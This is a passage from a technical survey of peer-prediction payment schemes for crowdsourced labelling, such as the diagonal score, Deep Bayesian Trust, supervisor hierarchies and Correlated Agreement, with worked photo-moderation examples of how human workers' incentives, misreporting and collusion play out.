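| Work and report a seen 0 as 1 half the time | 0.25 | $1.50 | −$0.50 |

Looking at a random half of the photographs and answering 0 to the others also gives R = 0.25, but it costs only $1 in effort, so it nets $0.50. If β were $3, reporting honestly would still be best once she had looked at the photographs, but she would earn $1.50 for $2 of effort, so she would do better to skip the batch.

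### Workers outside the guarantee

With two answers, the ability condition is easy to meet. Each row of A sums to one, so both column comparisons reduce to the same requirement, A[0,0] + A[1,1] > 1. Goel and Faltings illustrate their theorem with a worker who is right more than half the time on each answer, but add in a footnote that the weaker requirement on the sum is enough. Liu and Chen state this requirement as error rates that sum to less than one, and cite a proof that this is equivalent to each observation raising the probability of the corresponding truth.

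A worker can meet this condition while missing most violations. Suppose someone clears 95% of harmless photographs and catches only 20% of the bad ones. This worker is four times as likely to see a violation in a photograph that contains one as in a photograph that doesn't, so reporting a violation when they see one raises the expected score. R is 0.15, so honest work is dominant once β exceeds about $13.30.

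With three or more answers, a positive R no longer guarantees honest reporting. Suppose the operator wants workers to separate harmless photographs (0) from mild violations (1) and serious ones (2), and one worker has

A = [[0.9, 0.05, 0.05], [0.2, 0.4, 0.4], [0.05, 0.45, 0.5]].

She is good at recognising harmless photographs but often mistakes serious violations for mild ones. Honest work gives R = 0.9 + 0.4 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.80, well above zero. But the largest entry in the middle column, (0.05, 0.4, 0.45), is in the bottom row, so she is more likely to see a mild violation when the truth is serious than when it is mild. If she reports every mild violation she sees (1) as serious (2), her probability of being right falls from 0.4 to 0 on mild violations and rises from 0.5 to 0.95 on serious ones. R increases to 0.9 + 0 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. At β = $6 and C = $2, she nets $3.10 instead of $2.80.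 Increasing β will not make her report honestly, because it also multiplies the gain from misreporting.

Goel and Faltings' reply, that such deviations make the reports more accurate, may not hold here, depending on what the requester needs. If the three truths are equally common, overall accuracy rises from 60% to about 62%. But if 60% of the photographs are harmless, 30% are mild violations and 10% are serious, honest reports are right 71% of the time and the better-paid reports only 63.5%. The score gives every truth equal weight, so it can reward a worker for doing worse on a common answer to do better on a rare one. The misreporting also destroys information, because the operator can't separate the merged reports again and loses evidence it could have combined with other workers' answers. If the reports were honest, an operator who knew A could still change every 1 to a 2 when that suited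 its purpose. The reply is more convincing for yes/no tasks, where the operator can undo a reversal.

To restore the guarantee for such a worker, the operator can clarify the instructions, which may change A, or merge the two answers she confuses. If it asks only whether a photograph breaks the rules, she clears 90% of harmless photographs and catches between 80% and 95% of violations, depending on the mix, and honesty is dominant again at a high enough β. The operator could also change the weights. Counting a correct 1 as 1.2 points and the other correct answers as 1 would give her 1.88 for honesty and 1.85 for the misreporting. But the operator would need to know her error rates beforehand, and "always 1" would become the best guess for anyone who hadn't looked.

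### Setting the pay level

The operator has to set β high enough to motivate the least able worker it wants to include. The threshold is C divided by that worker's honest R, so it rises quickly as ability falls. For the $2 batch, a worker who is right 90% of the time on each kind of photograph has R = 0.8 and needs β above $2.50. The less skilled worker needs more than $4, and someone who is right 55% of the time on each kind has R = 0.1 and needs more than $20. Because β is the same for everyone, including that last worker would mean paying the best one about $16 for $2 worth of effort, so most operators would presumably leave the last worker out.

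What workers believe about themselves also matters. They would only need to know that they satisfy the ability condition if effort had no cost, but since it does, they have to think that their R is above C/β, which is one third at β = $6. If the less skilled worker underestimates her R as 0.3, she will expect $1.80 for $2 of effort and skip the work, even though she would have gained from doing it. The operator can set β somewhat higher to allow for such underestimates, or give workers feedback on a few practice tasks.

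A worker below the threshold does best by guessing, which earns nothing on average, so she has no reason either to join or to stay away. *Dwelling on the Negative*, a 2013 paper by Witkowski, Bachrach and colleagues, uses negative payments in a peer-prediction setting so that workers below a chosen quality expect to lose money by taking part, while those above it still join and make the effort. The operator's expected cost is the same as under the cheapest scheme it could use if it observed quality directly. With the diagonal score, deducting a further 50 cents from everyone's pay would have a similar effect. At β = $6, only workers with an R above about 0.42 would then expect to gain by joining.

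However, many platforms don't let an operator take money from workers. The lowest possible R is −1, so adding a fixed fee of β per batch keeps every payment at zero or above. The fee doesn't change which strategy is best. The less skilled worker nets $7 from honest work and $6 from guessing, the same $1 difference as before. But someone can now sign up, guess without looking at the photographs, and expect to earn $6.

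## Extending the check from a few known answers to many workers

The score in the previous section requires an estimate of each worker's trustworthiness matrix T, which so far has meant giving every worker gold tasks. A site with 780 workers and 30 gold photographs in each batch pays for 23,400 judgements that its own staff have already made. Goel and Faltings designed the Deep Bayesian Trust mechanism to estimate the same matrices with far fewer such judgements, by using workers whose accuracy is already known as references for others.

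### How the pool grows

The operator keeps a pool of already answered tasks and an estimate of how trustworthy those answers are.

1. The operator puts the gold tasks and their answers into the pool. Gold answers are always right, so their T is the identity matrix.
2. The operator picks a set of answered tasks from the pool and publishes several batches. Each batch mixes those tasks with new ones.
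3. A worker chooses a batch and submits reports on all of it. The operator compares the worker's reports with the pool's answers on the shared tasks and estimates the worker's T.
4. The operator pays the worker β·R, where R is the diagonal score, without waiting for anyone else to finish.
5. If the worker's reports pass a test of informativeness, the operator adds them to the pool along with the estimated T.
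6. The operator repeats steps 2 to 5 until it has enough answers to every task.

After the first round, each new worker's batch includes some of the non-gold tasks that an earlier worker did, and that earlier worker becomes the new worker's peer. In Goel and Faltings' simulations, each reference (the gold tasks or a peer) serves five workers, so successive rounds have 5, 25, 125 and 625 workers. Only the first five do the 30 gold tasks, which makes 150 judgements on known answers instead of the 23,400 needed if all 780 workers did them. Goel and Faltings point out that requesters usually want several workers' answers to each task anyway, so the later overlaps are still useful. Each set of shared tasks also reaches only a few workers, which makes it harder for them to identify those tasks by comparing batches.

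The pool holds batches rather than trusted workers, so a worker who comes back for a second batch gets a new estimate of T, and no one earns a permanent reputation that they could later exploit.

### Recovering a worker's accuracy from a peer's reports

The difficult step is the third one, because a peer's answers are sometimes wrong. Suppose that half of the photographs break the rules, and that the peer is the less skilled worker from earlier, who reported honestly. The operator has already estimated her matrix as

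T′ = [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]].

She reports 0 on 55% of all photographs (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3), and about 73% of those are harmless (0.40 / 0.55). When she reports 1, about 22% of the photographs are harmless (0.10 / 0.45).

In general, let w(g | z) be the probability that the truth is g when the peer reports z. By Bayes' rule,

w(g | z) = T′[g,z] · P(g) / q(z),

where P(g) is the share of tasks whose true answer is g and q(z) is the share of tasks on which the peer reports z. Now let q(y | z) be the share of shared tasks on which the new worker reports y, among those on which the peer reported z. If the two workers' reports are independent once the truth is fixed, then

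q(y | z) = Σ_g T[g,y] · w(g | z).

The operator can count the left-hand side and calculate the weights w, so the only unknowns are the K² entries of the new worker's T. There are K² equations, one for each pair of reports.

Suppose the new worker reports 0 on 70.9% of the photographs that the peer marked 0, and on 35.6% of those that the peer marked 1. The two equations for T[0,0] and T[1,0] are

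0.727 · T[0,0] + 0.273 · T[1,0] = 0.709

0.222 · T[0,0] + 0.778 · T[1,0] = 0.356.

Multiplying the first by 11 and the second by 9 clears the fractions, and leaves 8·T[0,0] + 3·T[1,0] = 7.8 and 2·T[0,0] + 7·T[1,0] = 3.2. Subtracting the first from four times the second gives 25·T[1,0] = 5, so T[1,0] = 0.2 and T[0,0] = 0.9. Each row sums to one, which gives the rest:

T = [[0.9, 0.1], [0.2, 0.8]].

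The new worker's R is 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7. The operator can tell that she is better than the peer who served as her reference, even though it doesn't know the correct answer for any of the photographs they share.

With two answers there is a shortcut. Subtracting one equation from the other gives

R = [q(0 | 0) − q(0 | 1)] / [w(0 | 0) − w(0 | 1)].

The numerator is how much the new worker's reports vary with the peer's, which is 0.709 − 0.356, or 0.354 when computed from the unrounded values. The denominator is how much the truth varies with the peer's reports, which is 0.727 − 0.222 = 0.505. Their ratio is again 0.7.

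### Why the other workers' strategies drop out

This score differs from earlier peer prediction because it divides by the denominator. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule rewards agreement on shared tasks minus agreement on unrelated ones. With two possible answers, that difference equals 2 · P(0) · P(1) times the product of the two workers' R values, so a worker's reward is proportional to her peer's R. Deep Bayesian Trust in effect divides out the peer's R. The table shows both quantities for the new worker, who reports honestly, as the less skilled peer's strategy varies.

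| Peer's strategy | Peer's R | Agreement above chance | New worker's R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 0.5 | 17.5 points | 0.7 |
| Work and report a seen 0 as 1 half the time | 0.25 | 8.75 points | 0.7 |
| Work and report the opposite | −0.5 | −17.5 points | 0.7 |
| Always answer 0 | 0 | 0 points | No estimate from this peer |

A peer who reverses every answer does no harm, because the operator has already measured the reversal. Her "no" suggests a violation, so the numerator and denominator both change sign and their ratio stays the same. Even if every worker reversed every answer, the operator would detect it from the first round's gold tasks and correct for it in every later round.

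A lazy peer's reports have no connection to the truth, so w(0 | z) is the same whatever she reports and the denominator is zero. The informativeness test keeps such batches out of the pool. A batch passes if the peer used every possible answer at least once and the equations have a single solution, even if she was dishonest or unskilled. Both conditions depend only on the peer's reports and her T, so the operator can run the test before giving her tasks to anyone else. With two possible answers, the test amounts to R′ ≠ 0, where R′ is the peer's own score.

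With more than two possible answers, the test is stricter. The worker in the previous section who reported every mild violation as serious never uses the answer "mild", which leaves two equations for every three unknowns. Her pay is good, but her batch cannot serve as a reference. Goel and Faltings explain the test by saying that no two reports may imply the same probabilities for the truth, but when K is above two, the operator needs the stronger condition that T′ is invertible. If "serious" implied probabilities exactly halfway between those for "harmless" and "mild", for example, its equation would be the average of the other two and would add nothing.

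Because the mechanism corrects for informative peers and excludes uninformative ones, a worker's expected pay is the same for any peer she can be assigned, whatever the others do. It equals β times her own diagonal score, just as if she had done gold tasks. The proof from the previous section therefore applies unchanged, and the mechanism is DUSIC under the same conditions on ability and β.

A worker who uses a heuristic strategy, ignoring the photographs, still earns nothing on average, as with gold tasks. She reports 0 equally often whether her peer reported 0 or 1, so the numerator is zero. This holds for every admitted peer, so a group gains nothing by agreeing on a default answer.

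A worker in the fourth round needs no larger payments than one in the first, because β does not depend on the worker's chance of facing a gold task or an honest peer. In many other schemes that mix gold tasks with peers' reports, the operator has to pay more as that chance falls.

If every worker is lazy, the operator has to go back to giving everyone gold tasks, but a partly lazy crowd is less of a problem. When the operator uses each reference to check five workers, the number of references is multiplied each round by five times the share of batches that are informative. The number therefore keeps growing as long as more than one worker in five submits an informative batch. Below that share, it tends to shrink until no references are left, and the operator has to start again with more gold tasks.

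### Equal pay for equal accuracy

Goel and Faltings call a payment rule fair if a worker's expected reward is proportional to the accuracy of her reports and does not depend on her peer's strategy or skill. They credit Kamar and Horvitz with noticing in 2012 that rules based on peers can fail this standard. The rule in the table's agreement column fails it, because the same honest work is worth 17.5 points with one peer and 8.75 with another. A worker could earn less than someone less accurate who happened to be paired with a better peer.

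Deep Bayesian Trust meets the standard if "accuracy" means the diagonal score rather than the share of correct answers. Goel and Faltings prove this only in the limit of many shared tasks, and only for average pay. How much a worker's pay varies by luck still depends on her peer. Suppose the new worker shares 100 photographs with her reference and β is $6, so that she earns $4.20 on average. If the references are gold photographs, half of them violations, the standard deviation of her pay is about $0.42. It rises to about $1.12 with the less skilled peer, and to nearly $6 with a peer who is right only 55% of the time on each kind of photograph.

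The jump occurs because the denominator shrinks. For the 55% peer, the probability that a photograph is harmless is 0.55 after a report of 0 and 0.45 after a report of 1, so the denominator is 0.1. The new worker is expected to report 0 on 58.5% of the photographs the peer reported as 0 and on 51.5% of those the peer reported as 1. With about 50 photographs in each group, chance can easily shift the difference between those rates by ten percentage points, and dividing by 0.1 turns that into a shift of 1 in R. Changing a single report moves her R by 0.2 and her pay by $1.20.

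The peer's T is an estimate, and so is the T of the peer's own peer, so errors accumulate along the chain. These errors do limited damage, at least when there are two possible answers. If the operator had estimated the less skilled worker's matrix as [[0.75, 0.25], [0.35, 0.65]], the denominator would be 0.404 instead of 0.505, and the new worker's R would be 0.875 instead of 0.7. The wrong denominator multiplies the reward for every strategy by the same factor, so heuristic strategies still earn zero and honest reporting still earns the most, unless the operator gets the sign of the peer's R wrong or overestimates the peer so much that the new worker's pay no longer covers her effort.

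Wrong signs are most likely with peers who are close to guessing. Goel and Faltings require only that R not be exactly zero, which excludes a worker who always answers 0. But someone who answers 100 gold photographs at random will typically have an R around 0.1 above or below zero, and hardly ever exactly zero. In practice, the operator needs a margin, such as admitting only batches with R above 0.3 or below −0.3. A wider margin makes the estimates steadier but slows the growth of the pool.

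### What the equations assume

The operator must know the base rates P(g) or estimate them from the gold answers. With two possible answers, a mistake in the base rates also changes only the denominator. An operator who believed that 60% of the photographs were harmless, when the true share was 50%, would calculate the new worker's R as 0.71. With three or more possible answers, a wrong base rate can make some correct answers worth more than others, as wrong prizes do under the 1/Prior score.

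Independence given the truth matters more. Suppose the new worker and her peer both run the photographs through the same software and submit its output. The software has the matrix T′, so each worker's true R is 0.5. Their reports always match, so the numerator is 1 and the estimated R is 1 / 0.505, or 1.98, almost twice the score of a perfect worker. At β = $6, the new worker would earn $11.88 for reports worth $3. The operator would notice a problem in this extreme case, because the equations give T[0,0] = 1.54, an impossible probability. If the workers shared only some of their mistakes, the inflated score could look like ordinary skill.

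The mechanism also relies on uniform strategies in a way that direct gold checks do not. The operator estimates a peer's T from the tasks she shared with her own reference, then applies it to the rest of her batch. If she recognised the shared tasks, worked only on those and guessed at random on the rest, she would enter the pool with an R′ of 0.5 even though her other answers were worthless. Anyone scored against those other answers would earn about zero, even if they had worked honestly.

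The proofs let the number of tasks that a worker shares with her peer go to infinity. This means that pairs of workers share more tasks, not that more workers do each task.

### Other ways to spend gold tasks

Giving gold tasks to every worker remains the most direct method. It doesn't rely on peers, so workers' shared mistakes don't affect the check and errors can't accumulate. However, good gold tasks are scarce. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) study annotators who produce the preference data that companies use to train language models. They conclude that gold questions should have highly certain answers and look like ordinary ones. Preference questions with answers that nobody would dispute are presumably few and unusual. In their experiments, questions that met both criteria revealed annotators' behaviour better than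 the instructed checks traditionally used in surveys.

Gao and colleagues analyse a cheaper method, in which the operator checks each worker only with a fixed probability p and otherwise pays a constant amount. Honest work can still be dominant, because a worker's pay doesn't depend on anyone else. But she must put in the effort for a whole batch while her reward depends on her work only with probability p, so the less skilled worker's threshold for β rises from $4 to $4/p. To check only about five of its 780 workers, the operator would need a β above $624 for $2 worth of effort. Goel and Faltings compare this to public transport, where the fine has to be very high if inspectors rarely check tickets. The average payment need not be higher than before, but few operators could run a scheme in which a handful of people win or lose hundreds of dollars on one batch.

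The alternative is to cap the stakes and keep checking a constant share of workers, in which case the number of checks grows with the crowd. This is the starting point for de Alfaro, Faella and colleagues (2016), in *Incentives for Truthful Evaluations*. In their main model, workers choose how careful to be. A worker picks an error probability e and pays f(e) in effort per task, where each further reduction in errors costs more than the last. If a check finds a mistake, the worker pays a fine F. With k tasks in a batch, her total expected loss is k·f(e) + e·p·F, and she will keep her error rate below a target ε if

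p · F > −f′(ε) · k.

Suppose at an error rate of 10%, removing one more percentage point of error costs a worker 0.1 cents per photograph, or 2 cents for a batch of 20. A fine of just over $2 is enough if the operator checks every worker, but it has to exceed $200 if the operator checks one worker in a hundred. When several workers do the same photograph, one check covers all of them. De Alfaro and colleagues show how to arrange the tasks so that each check covers k different workers. With five workers per photograph, this would reduce 780 checks to 156, though the number of checks would still rise in proportion to the number of workers.

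Fixed-probability checking also provides a common scale for comparing payment rules. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) rates a rule by the share of tasks that an operator would have to spot-check to get the same performance, for example in motivating effort. A designer can then see how much checking the rule saves.

### The supervisor hierarchy

De Alfaro and colleagues arrange the workers in a tree to stop the number of checks from growing. A trusted supervisor at the top shares one task with each worker on the first level. Each of those workers shares one task with each of several workers on the second level, and so on down. If a worker's answer on the shared task differs from that of the person above her, she pays the fine. Everyone does ordinary tasks, and nobody knows which ones are shared. With 20 tasks per worker, three levels hold 20 + 400 + 8,000 = 8,420 workers, and the supervisor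 does 20 tasks.

The incentive does not fade on the way down, although workers above make mistakes. Take tasks with two answers and suppose the superior is wrong with probability e′. A worker who makes one percentage point fewer errors reduces her chance of a mismatch by 1 − 2e′ points. As long as the superior keeps e′ below ε, a fine that is large enough to satisfy

F ≥ −f′(ε) · k / (1 − 2ε)

will keep the worker below ε as well. In the example, a fine of $2.50 is enough at every level, compared with just over $2 for workers whom a perfect supervisor always checks. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. With a smaller fine, there are cases in which error rates creep up from level to level until they pass the target.

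It follows that in every Nash equilibrium, all workers keep their error rates below ε. The supervisor checks first-level workers, so they have a reason to be careful whatever anyone else does. Second-level workers know this and so have a reason to be careful too, and the same reasoning applies at each level down the tree. "Truthful" here means accurate enough, not reporting in a particular way. The result also holds when workers differ in ability. If they are proficient enough on average, every proficient worker is accurate in every equilibrium, even without knowing the others' costs of effort.

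This removes the lazy equilibria of ordinary peer prediction, but below the first level the guarantee is weaker than dominance. A worker on the third level has to believe that her superior is careful, which requires her superior to have believed the same about the first level. If her superior answers "no" to everything, her best response is to do the same, because the fine depends on whether the two answers match and isn't corrected for how informative the superior's answers are. Deep Bayesian Trust makes that correction, so its workers don't need this belief.

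Workers in the tree also have to know their level. If nobody does, a worker who expects all the others to answer "no" knows that the supervisor checks only 20 of the 8,420 workers, which gives her about a 0.2% chance of being checked by the supervisor. Answering "no" is then the safe choice, and laziness is an equilibrium again. De Alfaro and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever the number of workers is more than twice the number of tasks each one does. Telling workers their level solves the problem and takes very little information, since even a huge crowd fits into a few levels.

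Workers who know their level can also see that the hierarchy treats them unequally. A first-level worker who makes 10% errors will differ from a perfect supervisor 10% of the time. An equally accurate worker below her, whose supervisor also makes 10% errors, will differ from that supervisor 18% of the time (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1). With a $2.50 fine, the expected penalties are 25 and 45 cents for equally accurate work. Goel and Faltings object to the hierarchy because of this inequality and because it requires revealing levels.

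But the hierarchy has practical advantages. It also works for numerical answers such as essay grades, where the fine is proportional to the squared difference between the worker's grade and the superior's. If superiors are right on average, a superior's random error adds the same amount to the expected fine however careful the worker is, so it doesn't change how much care is worth taking. Each worker needs only one task in common with the person above, and the operator can hand out all the work at once. Deep Bayesian Trust requires dozens of shared tasks per pair, and the operator has to wait for one round of reports before publishing the next round of tasks. Of the two, only the hierarchy is feasible for students who each grade five essays by the same deadline.

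## How the guarantee compares with equilibrium notions of truthfulness

Deep Bayesian Trust and the hierarchy both start from answers that the operator already trusts. Many operators have no such answers. Most payment rules in this literature don't need them, but their guarantee is weaker than DUSIC because they only make honesty an equilibrium, usually the best-paid one. How much the weaker guarantee matters depends on what the other workers might do instead of answering honestly. Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule for yes/no tasks is the simplest example.

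### Agreement beyond chance

The operator scores a worker by picking a photograph that both she and a peer judged and giving her a point if their reports match. It then picks one photograph that only she judged and another that only the peer judged, and subtracts a point if those two reports match. The worker doesn't know which photographs serve which purpose.

Suppose half of the photographs break the rules, and the worker and her peer both have the less skilled worker's proficiency matrix, [[0.8, 0.2], [0.3, 0.7]]. If both are honest, they match on 68% of the harmless photographs they share and 58% of the violations, or 63% overall. Each reports 0 on 55% of photographs, so their reports on different photographs match with probability 0.55² + 0.45² = 0.505. Each therefore expects 0.63 − 0.505 = 0.125 points.

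Dishonest reporting multiplies this figure by a simple factor. For a worker who makes the effort and uses reporting matrix S, let d = S[0,0] + S[1,1] − 1. Then d is 1 for honesty, −1 for reversing every answer, 0 for ignoring what she saw, and somewhere in between for anything else. A worker who skips the task also has d = 0. If the peer's factor is d′, each of them expects

0.125 · d · d′.

| Peer's strategy | Worker is honest | Worker reverses every answer | Worker always answers 0 |
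|---|---|---|---|
| Work and report honestly | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0 |
| Work and report the opposite | −0.125 | 0.125 | 0 |
| Always answer 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula implies most of what Dasgupta and Ghosh prove for this case. No pair of strategies can earn more than 0.125, and a pair earns that much only if both workers are honest or both reverse their answers. The formula also shows why honesty isn't dominant, since the worker's best choice of d depends on the sign of d′.

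Deep Bayesian Trust avoids both problems, because it corrects for a peer who reverses every answer and excludes one who is idle.

Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling*, explain the failure in terms of information. Dasgupta and Ghosh's score never exceeds a measure of how much two workers' reports reveal about each other, and it equals that measure when both are honest. With two possible answers, the measure is the absolute value of the same product, 0.125 · |d · d′|. If the operator could pay that amount, honesty would do at least as well as any other strategy against every peer, though it would still tie with reversal and earn nothing against an idle peer. But the operator has to estimate the measure from the reports, and Kong and Schoenebeck's proof assumes an unlimited number of tasks.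 Kong's determinant rule does not need that assumption.

How much a worker must trust her peer now depends on the pay. Suppose the operator pays 16 cents per point and effort costs one cent per photograph. Two honest workers each earn 2 cents and keep 1 after the cost of effort. A worker who thinks her peer is either honest or idle should work if she puts the chance of honesty above one half. At 80 cents per point, a 10% chance is enough. Under plain agreement pay for the flagged photographs, the required confidence never fell below about 64%. It can fall lower here because idle workers gain nothing from a higher rate, but it never reaches zero. If the worker instead thinks her peer is either honest or reversing her answers, no rate of pay makes honest work worthwhile unless she thinks honesty is more likely.

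### Three or more answers

With more answers, the same score can reward dishonesty even when the peer is honest. Take two workers like the one who confused mild and serious violations, with

A = [[0.9, 0.05, 0.05], [0.2, 0.4, 0.4], [0.05, 0.45, 0.5]],

and suppose that harmless photographs (0), mild violations (1) and serious ones (2) are equally common. Shnayder and colleagues analyse such cases with a matrix Δ. Its entry Δ[x,x′] is the probability that the worker observes x and the peer observes x′ on the same photograph, minus the probability of that pair on two different photographs. For these workers,

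Δ = [[0.137, −0.066, −0.071], [−0.066, 0.032, 0.034], [−0.071, 0.034, 0.037]].

Each row and column sums to zero, apart from rounding. Two honest workers each earn the sum of the diagonal, 0.206 points. If both report every mild violation as serious, they also earn the two entries of 0.034, for a total of 0.274 each. Honesty isn't even an equilibrium, because a worker who sees a mild violation and expects an honest peer gets 0.034 from reporting "serious" and 0.032 from reporting "mild".

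Shnayder and colleagues prove that the score works as intended if each observation makes every different answer from the peer less likely than usual, so that only the diagonal of Δ is positive. That is plausible when the answers are distinct, such as whether an animal swims, flies or walks. It's much less plausible for grades, since a grader who thinks an essay deserves a two should expect other graders to give more ones and threes than usual. They checked the condition on 325,523 peer assessments from 17 online courses, covering 104 questions. It held for about a third of the questions with three possible grades and for none of those with more.

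Their own rule, *Correlated Agreement*, gives a point for any pair of reports whose entry in Δ is positive, whether or not the two reports are the same. It subtracts a point for such pairs across different photographs, as before. In the example, the scores are

M = [[1, 0, 0], [0, 1, 1], [0, 1, 1]],

so "mild" and "serious" count as a match. With two answers and workers who tend to agree, the rule is the same as Dasgupta and Ghosh's.

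The proof takes two steps. Suppose the worker turns each observation x into a report r(x), and the peer turns x′ into r′(x′). The expected score is

Σ Δ[x,x′] · M[r(x), r′(x′)],

where the sum runs over all pairs of observations. Every entry of M is 0 or 1, so the total cannot exceed the sum of the positive entries of Δ, and two honest workers collect exactly those entries, 0.274 in the example. If instead a worker gives the same report whatever she sees, the value of M no longer depends on x. The sum then adds up whole columns of Δ, each of which is zero, so she expects nothing, whatever the peer does. The score is linear in each worker's strategy, so random strategies can't do better.

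The drawback is that the rule gives workers no reason to distinguish between answers that count as a match. A worker who calls every violation serious earns the same 0.274 as an honest one, and so does a worker who swaps "mild" and "serious". If telling mild from serious violations takes extra effort, workers do best to stop once they know that a photograph breaks the rules. Shnayder and colleagues found no answers merged in this way in roughly half of the 104 course questions. They also prove that no rule of this type that uses only the signs of Δ can avoid the problem, and that for some patterns of observations even a rule that uses all of Δ would fail.

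An operator who doesn't know the signs can estimate them from the reports. The operator splits the tasks in half and scores each half using the signs estimated from the other, so a worker's reports on a task don't affect the scoring matrix for that task. Kong points out that this version makes honesty dominant when there are infinitely many tasks, although Shnayder and colleagues did not claim this. If the peer reverses every answer, the estimated signs also reverse, and the operator pays for disagreement instead.

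Later variants keep most of the same assumptions. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) adapts the rule to groups of clients who train one model together. It lists as standard the assumptions that participants care only about expected pay minus effort, that effort is all or nothing, and that nobody can tell tasks apart before working on them.

### Defining and ordering the notions

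Let E(S, S′) be a worker's expected reward when she uses strategy S and her peer uses S′, and let I be the strategy of working and reporting honestly. The main notions of truthfulness in the literature differ in which expected rewards they compare.

- **Strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium:** E(I, I) > E(S, I) for every S other than I.
- **Strong truthfulness:** E(I, I) ≥ E(S, S′) for every pair of strategies, with a tie only if both workers use the same relabelling.
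- **Informed truthfulness:** the same inequality, but any other pair may tie as long as both workers' reports depend on what they saw.
- **Dominant truthfulness:** E(I, S′) ≥ E(S, S′) for every S and S′. If a suitable peer is honest, the inequality must be strict for every S that is not a relabelling.
- **DUSIC:** the same inequality, but strict for every S other than I and every S′.

Strong truthfulness implies informed truthfulness and makes honesty a strict equilibrium. Informed truthfulness implies that honesty is an equilibrium, but there may be ties, as with "mild" and "serious". Honesty can be a strict equilibrium without informed truthfulness, since under agreement pay the lazy equilibrium paid more than the honest one. DUSIC implies dominant truthfulness, makes honesty a strict equilibrium, and leaves no other equilibrium in uniform strategies.

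Approximate versions allow a small gain from dishonesty. For Correlated Agreement with estimated signs, Shnayder and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, no pair of strategies earns more than ε above honesty, and uninformed strategies earn strictly less than honesty. The operator can make δ and ε as small as it likes by using more tasks. This guarantee may be enough in practice, since few workers would look for a tiny gain.

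In the table, "loses" means that a worker who deviates alone earns strictly less than an honest one, if the belief in the last column is correct and the pay covers the effort.

| Notion | Skipping work or constant answers | Relabelling | Partial misreporting | Whole group deviating together | What the worker must believe about others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict Bayes-Nash equilibrium | Loses | Loses | Loses | Can pay more | They are honest |
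| Strong truthfulness | Loses | Loses | Loses | Never pays more, ties if all relabel alike | They are honest |
| Informed truthfulness | Loses | Can tie | Can tie | Never pays more, can tie if reports are informed | They are honest |
| Dominant truthfulness | Loses | Can tie | Loses | Can pay more | One suitable peer is honest |
| DUSIC | Loses | Loses | Loses | Can pay more, but each member gains by returning to honesty | Nothing, beyond uniform strategies |

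A rule that satisfies a stronger notion in this table isn't necessarily better. Burrell and Schoenebeck (2022), in *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction*, note that it may do so only approximately or under stronger assumptions. For example, Dasgupta and Ghosh's score is strongly truthful for yes/no tasks if workers tend to be right, while Correlated Agreement satisfies the weaker notion of informed truthfulness for tasks with any number of possible answers. Burrell and Schoenebeck also simulated peer grading and reanalysed real grading data, and found that the theoretical notion was a somewhat noisy predictor of how well a rule resisted strategic graders.

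The table leaves out strategies that link one task to another, because dominant truthfulness and DUSIC usually cover only uniform strategies. Frongillo defines a joint-task strategy as one that maps a worker's whole list of observations to a whole list of reports, so her answer about the fifth photograph may depend on what she saw in the second. *Limits of Finite-Sample Dependence Measures under Data Processing Inequality* notes that its version of dominant truthfulness does not cover such strategies. Dasgupta and Ghosh's equilibrium result is broader in one respect, because it lets a worker use a different strategy on each task.

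### Dominant honesty that pays less than collusion

Dominant truthfulness doesn't imply informed truthfulness. Dominance concerns what is best for one worker when the others' behavior is held fixed, while informed truthfulness concerns whether the whole group could earn more by doing something else. A worker's pay can depend on her peer in ways that don't affect her own choice but do affect which outcome the group would prefer.

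DUSIC doesn't imply informed truthfulness either. Under the gold rule with β = $6, the less skilled worker earned $3 for a batch of 200 photographs and kept $1 after effort. Suppose the operator adds 5 cents for every "no" that the worker's peer reports. The worker can't affect this bonus, so honest work still earns $1 more than guessing, whatever the peer does. In a batch of 200 photographs, half of which break the rules, an honest peer reports "no" on 110, but a lazy peer can report "no" on all 200. If everyone is honest, each worker nets $1 + $5.50 = $6.50, and if everyone always answers "no", each gets $10.

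Rules more natural than this bonus can have a similar effect. Kong and Schoenebeck propose one that pays a worker for how much her reports help to forecast her peer's. The operator makes one forecast from how often the peer gives each report overall, and another from how often the peer does so on the photographs where the worker gave a particular report. If the operator measures accuracy by squared error, the payment is the average squared distance between the two forecasts. With enough tasks, honesty is dominant, because garbling her own reports can never make them more useful for forecasting. But her pay can rise if the peer garbles their own reports.

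Honesty can be dominant even when both workers would prefer that neither be honest, as happens with the workers who confuse mild and serious violations. Each expects 0.120 if both are honest, but 0.159 if both report every mild violation as serious. When one worker reports "harmless", the peer becomes less likely to report "mild" and less likely to report "serious". If the peer reports both kinds of violation as "serious", these two drops add up before the operator squares them, which makes the payment larger. Honesty is still dominant because a worker who returned to it while the other did not would earn very slightly more.

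How much this matters depends on whether workers can enforce agreements with one another. Collusion is hard to sustain under a DUSIC rule, but dominant truthfulness without strictness gives less protection against it. For example, under Kong and Schoenebeck's forecasting rule, all payments are zero when everyone is idle, and no worker can earn more by deviating alone.

If a worker's pay doesn't depend on the other workers, the two comparisons give the same result. With gold tasks, or with Deep Bayesian Trust once there are enough shared tasks, no group strategy can raise anyone's expected pay above what they would earn by working honestly.

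### When workers share a cheap signal

The equilibrium results above leave out shortcuts such as grading essays by their length. Gao and colleagues model these shortcuts. Each worker can either put in effort to get a useful observation or get a *cheap signal* without effort. In the simplest case, the cheap signal is unrelated to the ground truth, but every worker sees the same one. For photographs, it could be whether the last digit of the file name is odd.

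With such a signal, a lazy group can agree perfectly and still vary its answers. Suppose all workers answer "yes" when the digit is odd, which happens half the time. They always match on shared photographs and match half the time on different ones, so Dasgupta and Ghosh's score gives each of them 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 points on average, the highest score any pair of workers can expect on yes/no tasks. Workers who judge every photograph correctly can at most equal that score, and they also have to put in effort.

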